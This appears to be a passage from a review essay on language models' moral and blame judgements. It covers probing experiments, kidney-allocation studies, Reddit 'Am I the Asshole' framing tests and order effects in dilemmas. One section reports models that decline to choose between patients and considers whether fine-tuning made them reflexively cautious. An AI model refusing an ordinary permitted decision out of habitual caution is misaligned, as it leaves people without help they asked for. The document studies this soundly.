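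The models already encoded much of this information before they began to reason. Averaged over all layers and facts, probes were 73.8% accurate at the end of the prompt and 71.1% accurate just before the rating. Pushing at the end of the prompt changed the final rating much less consistently than pushing just before the rating, perhaps because the reasoning in between weakened the effect. In the two smallest models, the probes did not reliably beat a classifier given only the letters of the story, so wording could explain some of their success there.

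These results don't show that the model has good judgement. When Yu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B the benchmark, it matched the experts only about 15% of the time, worse than random guessing, and its ranking of people by blame was unrelated to the experts' ranking. Yet pushing its activity towards a duty or a deliberate act moved its ratings as predicted. A model can contain a direction that affects blame in the right way and still fail to apply it to the right people. The experiment also provides no evidence about large models, where these facts may affect blame differently.

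### Is agreement the right target?

The experts' ratings are not an independent check on the theory, because the experts were instructed to consider whether each person had acted intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily, and whether the person had broken an obligation. They did not see the labels for the five facts, but their ratings unsurprisingly reflect those facts. People without these instructions might weigh the facts differently.

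Of the original 8,800 questions, Yu and colleagues also dropped the 1,161 on which the two experts disagreed. This removed 17% of the Reddit questions and 11% of the others, so the benchmark leaves out many of the disputes that people find hard. If these questions had been kept, the benchmark could not have given a single right answer to every question, but some questions may not have one.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that most research on models' moral judgement has this problem. They surveyed 69 papers and found that 75% compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, while only 15% considered whether a verdict was reasonable. They argue that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, and that there is no neutral way to combine their opinions into one correct answer. They would instead check whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable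 range, whether it gives adequate reasons for them, whether it is consistent across similar cases, and whether its mistakes are ones a reasonable person might make.

Someone still has to decide what range of answers is acceptable, and human judgements are an obvious place to start. If one expert rates the soldier "low" and the other "medium", a benchmark could accept either and reject "no" and "high". The questions Yu and colleagues discarded would be useful for this. Some comparisons also have a clear right answer, since any reasonable judge would blame the spiteful cook more than the misled one.

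Whether agreement with people is a good target also depends on what the model is for. A lawyer predicting a jury's verdict needs a model that shares jurors' biases, but someone asking a chatbot whether to forgive a friend does not. If Alicke is right, a model that matched people perfectly would also blame a careless person more when that person is disliked. If the path model is closer to the truth, human ratings are a better guide, because they mostly follow the evidence.

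Judging a model by its stated reasons is also difficult, because those reasons may have nothing to do with its verdict. None of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested for this. The pushing experiments come closer, because they change the model's internal activity and measure the effect on the rating, but they do not check whether the model's written explanation mentions the fact that made the difference.

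Nearly all the papers also gave models stories in which the relevant facts were already picked out. Only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. The experiments behind the path model would be easy to adapt to test this. A researcher could tell a model only that a guest fell ill after dinner, and see whether it asks what the cook knew before blaming anyone.

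## From holding someone responsible to making them pay for it

It can be wrong to penalize someone for a harm even if they are to blame for it. Take a smoker whose kidneys fail. Smoking may have damaged the kidneys, and the smoker may be at fault for the damage, but whether the smoker should therefore have a lower place in the transplant queue is a separate question. Even a smoker who fully understood the danger might have the same claim to treatment as anyone else.

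In 1996 the philosopher Gary Watson drew a distinction that helps explain this. Conduct is *attributable* to a person if it comes from their own values and so reveals something about them. Causing harm is not enough, since the misled cook caused the illness without showing any disregard for the guest. People hold someone *accountable* when they demand better conduct and respond adversely if they don't get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson thought accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. Hieronymi (2019) credits him with the idea that a sanction is fair only if the person had an adequate opportunity to avoid it.

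Suppose the smoker started at thirteen in a home where everyone smoked. Smoking may now reflect their values, even though they never had much chance to avoid the habit. Someone could therefore attribute the smoking to them and still reject the penalty.

Some philosophers, including Scanlon and Angela Smith, deny that accountability requires these further conditions. They think others may hold a person accountable for bad conduct that reflects the person's own attitudes, however those attitudes arose. This view is easier to accept when holding someone accountable means criticizing them than when it means they lose a kidney.

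### The case for and against making patients pay

Davies, De Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility and Healthcare*, describe two patients with the same prospects who need the only available heart. One needs it partly because of choices they could have made differently. *Luck egalitarians* hold that inequalities are unjust unless they result from choices made in suitable circumstances. Their best argument here is fairness to the other patient, who may die because someone else's risky choices added to the demand for hearts. Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler argued in 1991 that people with alcohol-related liver failure might fairly receive lower priority for a transplant. The stakes are especially high for these patients because, as *Responsibility and Priority in Liver Transplantation* (2009) points out, they cannot survive on dialysis as kidney patients can.

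Critics answer that such choices are less free than they look. Addiction weakens control, and a single mother of three with two jobs may have no time to cook healthy meals. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* adds that it can be hard to show that drinking caused a particular patient's illness.

The economist John Roemer proposed judging people's responsibility by comparing them with others from the same background. On his account, a male steelworker who has smoked for 25 years is not responsible for it if that is typical of male steelworkers. Nir Eyal objects that pointlessly unwise choices often come from weak willpower or poor decision-making that is not the person's fault, so the people who choose worst may have the strongest claim to leniency. Other defenders of responsibility would penalise smokers only after offering them proper help to quit.

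Many luck egalitarians accept much of the criticism and so oppose penalties in practice. Some think responsibility should count only when people have had equal opportunities, and no real health system can assume they have. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Applying Luck Egalitarianism to Health Resource Allocation* (2024) favours a broad version of the theory that takes account of social disadvantage, and argues against giving smokers lower priority.

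Another objection is that the penalty can be far out of proportion to the fault. If a motorcyclist crashes without a helmet, hardly anyone thinks an ambulance crew should leave him on the road. Luck egalitarians can reply that when there is only one heart, somebody must go without it, and choosing at random is just as harsh on the loser. That is a good reply for scarce organs, but it doesn't solve the problem of outcome luck. Two people may smoke equally heavily, but only the one who falls ill is penalised. A tobacco tax would charge them both the same, but it would also charge a new parent who buys one celebratory cigar, and it would not supply any more organs.

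Critics also say that doctors should not judge their patients. Doctors often ask patients to take on a task, such as giving up smoking, without blaming them if they fail. *Ethics of Making Patients Responsible* defends this practice and argues that ranking patients by responsibility would force doctors to assign blame. Patients might also lie about their habits, which would make them harder to treat.

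In a chapter of Davies and colleagues' book, Lok Chan and colleagues reply that choosing between patients differs from punishing one of them. A doctor who gives the kidney to one patient is helping that patient and doesn't have to condemn the other. Experts could write the general rules, with exceptions for patients who had no real choice. This deals with the worry about condemnation, but patients would still have a reason to lie.

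Some clinicians interviewed for *There is no such thing as getting sick justly or unjustly* thought it could be fair to give lower priority to patients with harmful habits when resources were very scarce. More often, clinicians justified considering a patient's habits because they affect how likely treatment is to succeed. A surgeon who expects a smoker's wound to heal badly can give priority to another patient without thinking the smoker deserves less.

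### Two patients and one kidney

Chan and colleagues tested what ordinary people think about such choices. In their first experiment, 188 people recruited online read about two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients were alike except that Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly, and the kidney went to Patient A for that reason. Patient B stopped the harmful behaviour after the diagnosis in half of the stories and continued it in the other half. Participants rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour, for the kidney failure and for not being selected, each from 1 to 5.

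Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave the same stories to 12 language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They tested seven of the models both with and without reasoning, making 19 set-ups, and ran each set-up ten times on every version of the stories.

| Patient B's responsibility for | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models | Effect of stopping, people | Effect of stopping, all models |
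|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 | −0.79 | −0.89 |

The reasoning models' averages were almost identical to people's. Non-reasoning models held Patient B significantly less responsible for the kidney failure and for missing the transplant. For both people and models, stopping mattered most to judgments of responsibility for missing the transplant. Chan and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis gives patients a new opportunity to change, so those who carry on are more responsible.

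But "responsible for not being selected" is ambiguous. The story states that Patient B lost the kidney because of the behaviour, so a reader who found the decision outrageous could still agree that the behaviour led to it. Chan and colleagues worried that people might interpret the phrase in different ways, and asked about *fault* in their second experiment.

This time, 445 people chose whether to give the kidney to Patient A, Patient B, or one of them at random. Patient B had stopped the harmful behaviour, and the doctor expected both patients to do equally well, so prognosis gave no reason to prefer Patient A. One group read that the patients had known the behaviour could cause kidney failure, another that they had not known but could easily have found out, and a third that they had not known and could not easily have found out.

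People gave the kidney to Patient A 67.6% of the time and to Patient B 3.2% of the time, and otherwise opted for a random choice. Reasoning models chose Patient A in only 9.4% of their answers and non-reasoning models in 24.7%. Most of the remaining answers in both groups were for a random choice. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout nearly always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4-mini often chose Patient A but chose Patient B about a fifth of the time.

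Everyone also rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The last two columns cover only the stories in which Patient B knew the risk.

| Statement | People, all stories | Models, all stories | People, risk known | Models, risk known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B was responsible for the behaviour | 5.95 | 5.38 | 5.95 | 6.38 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 3.89 | 5.39 | 5.07 |
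| If A gets the kidney because of B's behaviour, that is B's own fault | 4.84 | 2.90 | 5.17 | 3.82 |
| Deciding on the basis of B's behaviour would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.61 | 3.81 | 5.30 |

Hosseini and colleagues also wrote versions about lung cancer treatment and hip replacement, adapted from studies by Björk, Lynøe and Juth, but they had no human answers to these for comparison. Random choice was again the most common answer.

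### Do models judge as people do but refuse to act on it?

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models' judgments of responsibility largely match people's, but that a stable commitment to fairness keeps the models from using those judgments to decide who gets treatment. They warn that a doctor who sees that a model also judges a patient responsible may wrongly expect it to base its treatment recommendation on that judgment.

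The agreement is less general than this suggests. Across the second experiment, models held Patient B much less responsible for the kidney failure than people did. Most of the difference comes from cases where Patient B could not easily have learned of the risk. The models' responsibility rating fell from 5.07 when Patient B knew the risk to 2.08 in those cases, while people's fell by only about 0.4. Models were almost as lenient when a person or an AI agent had wrongly told Patient B that the behaviour was safe, and it made little difference which of the two had said so.

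The design may have exaggerated this contrast. Each person read about only one level of knowledge, but each model was asked about all of them in the same conversation. The models' ratings still dropped sharply when the researchers asked every question in a new session, so the design cannot fully explain the contrast. People also took knowledge into account, although Hosseini and colleagues describe the human differences as non-significant. Chan and colleagues found that people thought Patient B significantly more at fault for losing the kidney if Patient B had known the risk. People chose Patient A 71% of the time when Patient B had known the risk, compared with 62% when the information had been unavailable.

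The low fault ratings may simply follow from the models' view of fairness. The question was whether it was Patient B's own fault *not to get the kidney*, and someone who thinks the allocation unfair will blame whoever made it. Neither experiment asked whether Patient B was at fault for the kidney failure, so the results don't show whether models accept that the patient was at fault and reject only the penalty, or reject both.

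At least some of the models let responsibility affect the decision. They gave Patient A the kidney in 24.2% of answers when Patient B had known the risk and in 7.5% when Patient B could not easily have known. This difference counts against the alternative reading that the models consider only need. Both patients need the kidney equally, so someone who held that view would draw lots in both cases. The models may have learned something close to this view from medical texts, since the American transplant network considers mainly biological facts and administrative ones such as time on the waiting list. Dickerson and colleagues (2025) found earlier that models rarely flipped a coin when patients differed in age, general health or number of dependants. So models can choose between patients, though counting dependants already goes beyond need.

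Another possibility is that fine-tuning has made models cautious about any answer that looks harsh or discriminatory. Models were also reluctant to suspect the whistleblowing doctor of malice. In a follow-up with five of the models, Hosseini and colleagues replaced "decide randomly" with "decline to choose". The models declined in 59.1% of answers, whereas they had decided randomly in 79.3%. Declining to choose does not give the patients an equal chance, so a belief in fair lotteries cannot explain those answers. Random choices also fell from 83% to 64% when the models answered each question in a fresh session, which would be surprising if they were following a settled principle.

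Hosseini and colleagues doubt that caution explains everything, because the models actively rated it unfair to use Patient B's behaviour. But a cautious model would probably give that rating too. Hosseini and colleagues also point out that random choices rose from 81.5% to 88.0% when models reasoned first, even though reasoning raised their ratings of responsibility. Most of the increase in random choices came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini.

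The researchers then examined the written reasoning or explanations from five set-ups. In 279 answers, the model rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose at random, and 97% of these answers acknowledged the responsibility and then cited fairness. The models are therefore unlikely to have overlooked the patient's responsibility. The answers are weaker evidence of why the models chose at random, because a model trained to be cautious could also learn to justify itself by appealing to fairness. The researchers sorted the answers mainly by keywords, a method they call coarse.

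Caution and principle probably both contribute, in proportions that differ between models. A few further tests could help to separate them:

- **Divide the chances.** Models could give each patient a percentage chance of getting the kidney. A model that thinks responsibility irrelevant should answer 50–50. An answer of 60–40 would show that responsibility counts a little, which a choice between three options can hide.
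- **Make Patient B's need greater.** If Patient A could live for years on dialysis and Patient B could not, a model that goes by need should choose Patient B. A model that avoids choosing whenever fault is in the story would still pick at random or decline.
- **Leave medicine.** One of two flatmates carelessly breaks a window, and somebody must pay for it. A principle about medical need gives no reason to split the bill, but a general reluctance to assign fault might.
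- **Look inside an open model.** Researchers could train a probe for fault, as Wu and Shi did for malice, and check whether it detects more fault than the model reports.

Comparing models before and after fine-tuning would be less decisive. It could show that training produced the preference for random choice, but not whether the preference reflects a consistent principle or a habit of caution, because training could produce either just as easily.

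## How the telling of a story shifts blame

A person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel decides who narrates it, what to leave out and how sorry to sound. Only some of these choices should affect the verdict. Adding that the forgetful cook remembered the allergy just before serving the dish should increase blame, because the cook then knew of the danger. Blame should stay the same if "the cook" becomes "I", if "not at all to blame" moves from the top of the list of answers to the bottom, or if the reader is angry about something else.

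A confession is harder to classify. Suppose the cook narrates the story and ends it with "I feel like I messed up." This adds nothing about the label or the allergy, and a scrupulous person might say it after a blameless accident. But people who are at fault may say it more often. If half of all narrators are at fault, and 30% of those at fault confess compared with 20% of the rest, the chance that a narrator who confesses is at fault is

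0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6

With these invented figures, a confession should raise a careful reader's estimate that the cook is guilty from 50% to 60%. A reader who becomes certain is responding to rhetoric. Nobody knows the real figures, so it is hard to say how far a confession should move a verdict.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) also argues that if readers can reasonably interpret two wordings of a text differently, a model's different answers do not show that it has failed. Human judgement does not settle which changes should matter, either. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several things that shift people's moral judgements, including how a story frames the outcome, how emotional it is and how close the people in it are. Emotional wording is usually not a good reason for more blame, but a close relationship may be, because it can create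 a duty.

### Seven models and a forum for quarrels

Much of the evidence comes from "Am I the Asshole", the Reddit forum that also supplied disputes for Yu and colleagues' benchmark. A narrator describes a conflict, and commenters say whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one is at fault, or ask for more information. The comment with the most net votes becomes the official verdict.

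In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave 10,826 of these posts to seven models that have since been replaced. The forum blamed the other party in 76.4% of the posts and the narrator in 17%. GPT-4 came close, blaming the other party in 75% and the narrator in 12.7%. Llama 2 7B blamed the narrator in 79.2% of posts, while Mistral 7B mostly blamed everyone or no one.

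In one post, the narrator refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for a sister with social anxiety. The seven models gave four different verdicts. The person who wrote the top comment blamed the narrator because too much was at stake to use the errand as a lesson in confidence. Most of the models discussed support and independence without taking into account that the sister needed emergency contraception.

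The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4 agreed with the forum more than any other model, but its alpha was only 0.34. When models judged the same posts again, most matched their own earlier judgments much more closely, with an alpha of 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for Claude Haiku, although Llama 2's was only 0.37. The disagreement between models therefore comes largely from lasting differences between them, not from chance variation in their answers.

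The models followed the forum more closely as a group. The more models chose a verdict, the larger the share of commenters who had chosen it, with the steepest rise when three to five models agreed. A split among models is a useful sign that people will disagree too. This pattern doesn't show that a vote among models would settle individual disputes well, since a program that always blamed the other party would match the official verdict 76.4% of the time.

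### The same quarrel in other words

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the same two researchers tested four newer models on 2,939 posts from early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote every post in 11 ways that were meant to keep the conflict the same. Surface edits removed a sentence, or changed or added a trivial detail such as the weather. Point-of-view edits removed the forum's jargon and told the story either in the first person, ending with "Am I at fault?", or in the third person, about "the main person". Persuasion cues added a short remark in favour of one side, such as a mention of what the narrator's friends thought.

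The researchers also varied the format of the question without changing the story. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message), or sent the post with no instructions. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All four |
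|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, three runs | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Surface edits | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasion cues | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation first | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
| No instructions | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55.0 |

On average, surface edits changed verdicts no more often than rerunning the model on unchanged text did, so the researchers treat their effect as noise. That is doubtful for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts changed almost twice as often after a surface edit as on unchanged text. The comparison also understates the effect of surface edits, because the figure for unchanged text counts a post if any of three runs differed, while the figures for edited text compare a single new answer with the usual verdict.

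Point of view has a much larger effect, but the narrator may not be the main reason. The first-person version keeps the same narrator but still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version, so most of the effect seems to come from something the two versions share, such as the loss of the forum's language. "Am I at fault?" is also a different question from "Am I the asshole?", because someone can be at fault for a small lapse without being an asshole. The researchers acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how deliberate an act seems. With both versions, the models less often blamed a single party and more often blamed everyone or no one.

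Rewriting a post changed only 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other party. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed most often, though the paper gives two figures for them, 30.2% and 54.0%. A rewrite was also more likely to change the verdict if the model had judged the original post inconsistently. Wording therefore matters most in close cases, which are probably also the ones where people most want advice. Of the verdicts that changed, 58% switched between blaming and clearing the narrator.

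The researchers conclude that the format of the question matters more than anything else they varied, but their samples make this hard to judge. They tested the rewrites on all the posts, where more than half of the original verdicts blamed the other party. They tested the formats on a smaller sample with equal numbers of four verdicts, so half of its posts had received one of the two least stable verdicts (everyone or no one at fault). Some of the apparent effect of format must come from this difference.

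The effect of removing the instructions is too large for that explanation. Some of the 55% will still be errors, because a second model had to sort the free replies into verdicts, and two people who did the same for 100 replies agreed on only 66.1% of them. But the replies were clearly more lenient. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth gave no verdict. Free replies are also the format closest to ordinary chatbot use, so tests that force a model to choose a label probably overstate how often it tells users they are in the wrong.

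Reasoning models were not clearly more stable. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the smaller sample. When a model rechecked its conclusion in all three formats, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it rechecked in none of them. Models seem to recheck when a dispute is hard, and verdicts on hard disputes change most easily, so rechecking probably doesn't cause the instability.

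### Confessing and pleading innocence

Three of the persuasion cues were meant to increase blame for the narrator, and all three did. In these cues, the narrator expressed guilt ("I feel like I messed up here"), admitted a habit ("This isn't the first time I've reacted this way") or reported that most people disapproved. Reported disapproval had the largest effect, increasing the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

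The other three cues were meant to help the narrator. Saying that the other party had "done this kind of thing before" helped most. But when narrators said that they had done nothing wrong, verdicts against them rose by 1.9 points. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally said that no one was at fault. When his closing question was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him for the same actions, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

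The researchers infer that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. This counts against the idea that models simply side with whoever is asking, since a flattering model should have accepted the plea of innocence. But the edits also removed text. In the tea story, the plea replaced a question that showed some self-doubt, and in another post the edit deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Remorse is evidence of a person's attitude, so the models may have been reacting to its absence.

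The cues that increased blame also mix evidence with rhetoric. A habit of overreacting is a new fact about the narrator that makes the latest outburst harder to excuse as a lapse. The opinion of friends is weaker evidence, because they have probably heard only one side. "I feel like I messed up" adds almost no information. A test could separate the effect of the habit from the effect of confessing it by having a neighbour report the habit instead. If blame rose equally in both versions, the models would be responding to the habit itself.

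A model's verdict can also depend on what other models say. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most. When pairs of models gave their verdicts at the same time and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. But when the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 was strongly inclined to follow a verdict it had seen before giving its own, so the order of speaking helped to decide who got the blame.

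### Machines, companies and victims

Blame may also depend on who the parties are. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked people and the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the blame of human drivers and driverless cars from 1 to 10. In one story, a car controlled partly by a human and partly by software kills a pedestrian, and either the human or the software causes the crash. The researchers wrote another story for the experiment so that the models could not have seen it in training. In that story, a supermarket's vehicle kills someone on the pavement after swerving to avoid a car that suddenly changed lane.

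| | Human driver | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control, people | 7.42 | 7.92 | 0.50 |
| Shared control, GPT-4 | 8.30 | 9.01 | 0.71 |
| Swerve, people | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 |
| Swerve, GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 |
| Swerve, GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 |

In the first story, GPT-4's gap in scale points was less than 1.5 times as large as people's, although Cohen's d (0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for people) makes it look almost four times as biased. GPT-4 exaggerated the human bias more clearly in the swerve story, where its gap was about twice as large as people's. It rated the machine almost exactly as people did but was much more lenient towards the human driver.

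The question about the machine was how far "the automated driving system *and its manufacturer*" should be blamed, so the ratings do not isolate a dislike of machines. They may also reflect that a company can test its cars for years before a crash, while a driver has a second to react. In a separate set of stories about bad luck, such as a falling tree, the researchers asked about the car alone. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less right than a human driver's, but less intentional, and in two of the four stories it rated the car as less responsible. Its explanations were that a car has no intentions and that its developers share the responsibility. American participants in the original experiment had judged the car's action more intentional and the car more responsible.

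Chu and colleagues leave open whether harsher blame for machines is a mistake. People may reasonably hold a machine to a higher standard if it can react faster than a person, and public blame can push a company to improve the machine. In the path model's terms, the machine and its maker may have been more able to prevent the harm. That defence of harsher blame is weaker if no driver could have avoided the crash.

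Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the *virtuous victim effect*, the tendency to rate people's moral character higher if they are victims. In one story, Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia does the same thing in both, but people rate her moral character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate breaks the iPad. The models' ratings rose by between 0.5 points (DeepSeek) and 1.9 points (Gemini).

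People rated a sexual assault victim's character 0.9 points lower when she had first agreed to intimacy and then asked the man to stop than when she had never agreed. Liu reports no such penalty in the models, but the test could hardly have detected one, because only the two ChatGPT models rated both victims and both gave each woman the maximum of 9.0. ChatGPT 5 Instant also gave 9.0 to the woman in a version with no assault.

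Liu also tested *halo effects*, in which status affects an unrelated judgement. For the same workplace discrimination, the models awarded 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, while people awarded 3 times as much. People sentenced a doctor who stole from patients to about eight months more than a receptionist who did the same, while some models gave the doctor the longer sentence and others gave it to the receptionist. Changing an expert witness's university from Ohio State to Yale affected the models' ratings less than people's.

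These results are preliminary. Each average comes from about ten runs, and Gemini's awards against companies ranged from $20 million to $325 million, so one extreme answer could change an average a lot. The experiment measured character, compensation and sentences, not blame, so it doesn't show whether a model that thinks better of Lucia also blames her classmate more.

### Making a model "angry"

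Anger about something unrelated makes people blame and punish more, though less so if they expect to have to justify their judgement. *Sparks of Rationality* reports two ways of imitating this in models. One puts the emotion in the prompt, using a persona or a story that tells the model how it feels. The other adds a vector associated with anger to the model's internal activity while it writes, without mentioning anger in the prompt. The models, which had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that a person "should be blamed" and that the punishment should be severe. Each statement appeared with the answer options in both orders.

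The injected vector raised both ratings more reliably when the model reasoned first, even though the emotion was irrelevant. The emotion probably affects the reasoning, which then affects the rating, so it has less influence when a model answers at once. When the emotion was in the prompt, models often reasoned about it, treating "I am angry" as a premise for a harsh answer. They may have been obeying a role rather than changing their judgement. Models also differed, with the Olmo3 models responding weakly to prompts but strongly to the vector.

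The vector may not represent anger specifically. Angry people recommend less help for welfare recipients, but the vector made several models recommend more, so it may also represent something like moral outrage or compassion. The stories also don't all describe negligence. In one, a car dealer knowingly sells a car with a hidden defect, which is dishonest rather than careless. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an angry user describes a quarrel, since the user's anger would also affect the story.

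### Calling the options "(A)" and "(B)"

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, varied only how a prompt presented the options in dilemmas where a driverless car with failed brakes must kill one group or another. The original prompt called the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". Renaming them "(A)" and "(B)" changed 19.8% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, 36.4% from Llama 3 8B, 38.3% from Mistral 7B and 53.2% from Llama 2 7B. Across 16 versions of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer for only 12.6% of the dilemmas, and Llama 2 did so for none.

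A model's preference for a label can look like a moral principle. In an earlier experiment, "Case 1" saved the larger group in 75% of the dilemmas that varied the number of people, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favor saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some of the models' apparent preferences disappeared. The models were much more reliable when one option killed people and the other killed nobody. As with the Reddit disputes, presentation mattered most when the choice was hard.

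Newer models still have this problem. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse, and used the answers to rank seven moral principles. Each model judged six sets of stories. Reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. This is a strict standard, because one swapped pair can alter a ranking of seven principles. GPT-5.2 did best, keeping the same ranking in three of six sets. The researchers turned reasoning off, and they note that order also affects people's moral choices.

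A common remedy is to average over several formats and orders, as *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* does. This stops one arbitrary choice of format from deciding the result, but it can also hide how unstable the answers are. When Wasson and colleagues averaged everything, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm to people or animals as the worst violation. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings the model produced in any single set.

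Format is more likely to distort single ratings than differences between versions of a story. Suppose a format adds half a point to every blame rating. A model then gives the forgetful cook 5.5 instead of 5 and the misled cook 1.5 instead of 1. Both ratings are wrong, but the gap is still 4 points. A constant bias like this cancels out if researchers assign runs to the two stories at random and keep everything else in the prompt the same.

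The findings most open to doubt are therefore those that depend on the level of a model's responses, such as Grok-4.3's agreement with the experts, the length of detention that models thought reasonable for an immigrant, and the share of answers that left the choice between two kidney patients to chance. Rankings of models are also open to doubt, because a format that suits one model may not suit another. The effect of custom in Arbel's negligence cases is safer, because each story had its own session and the same question followed every version. The effect of rule-breaking on causal ratings and the gap between judgments of the chairman's harm and his help are also safer.

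The answer format can also distort the difference between two ratings. If the forgetful cook already gets the top rating, a format that raises every other rating will shrink the gap, and in Liu's assault stories there was no room left for a gap. A format can also affect one version of a story more than the other, especially if one is a close case and the other is clear. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison in several formats and reporting each gap separately. If a model blames the forgetful cook more than the misled cook in every format, the labels on the answers are unlikely to be the reason.
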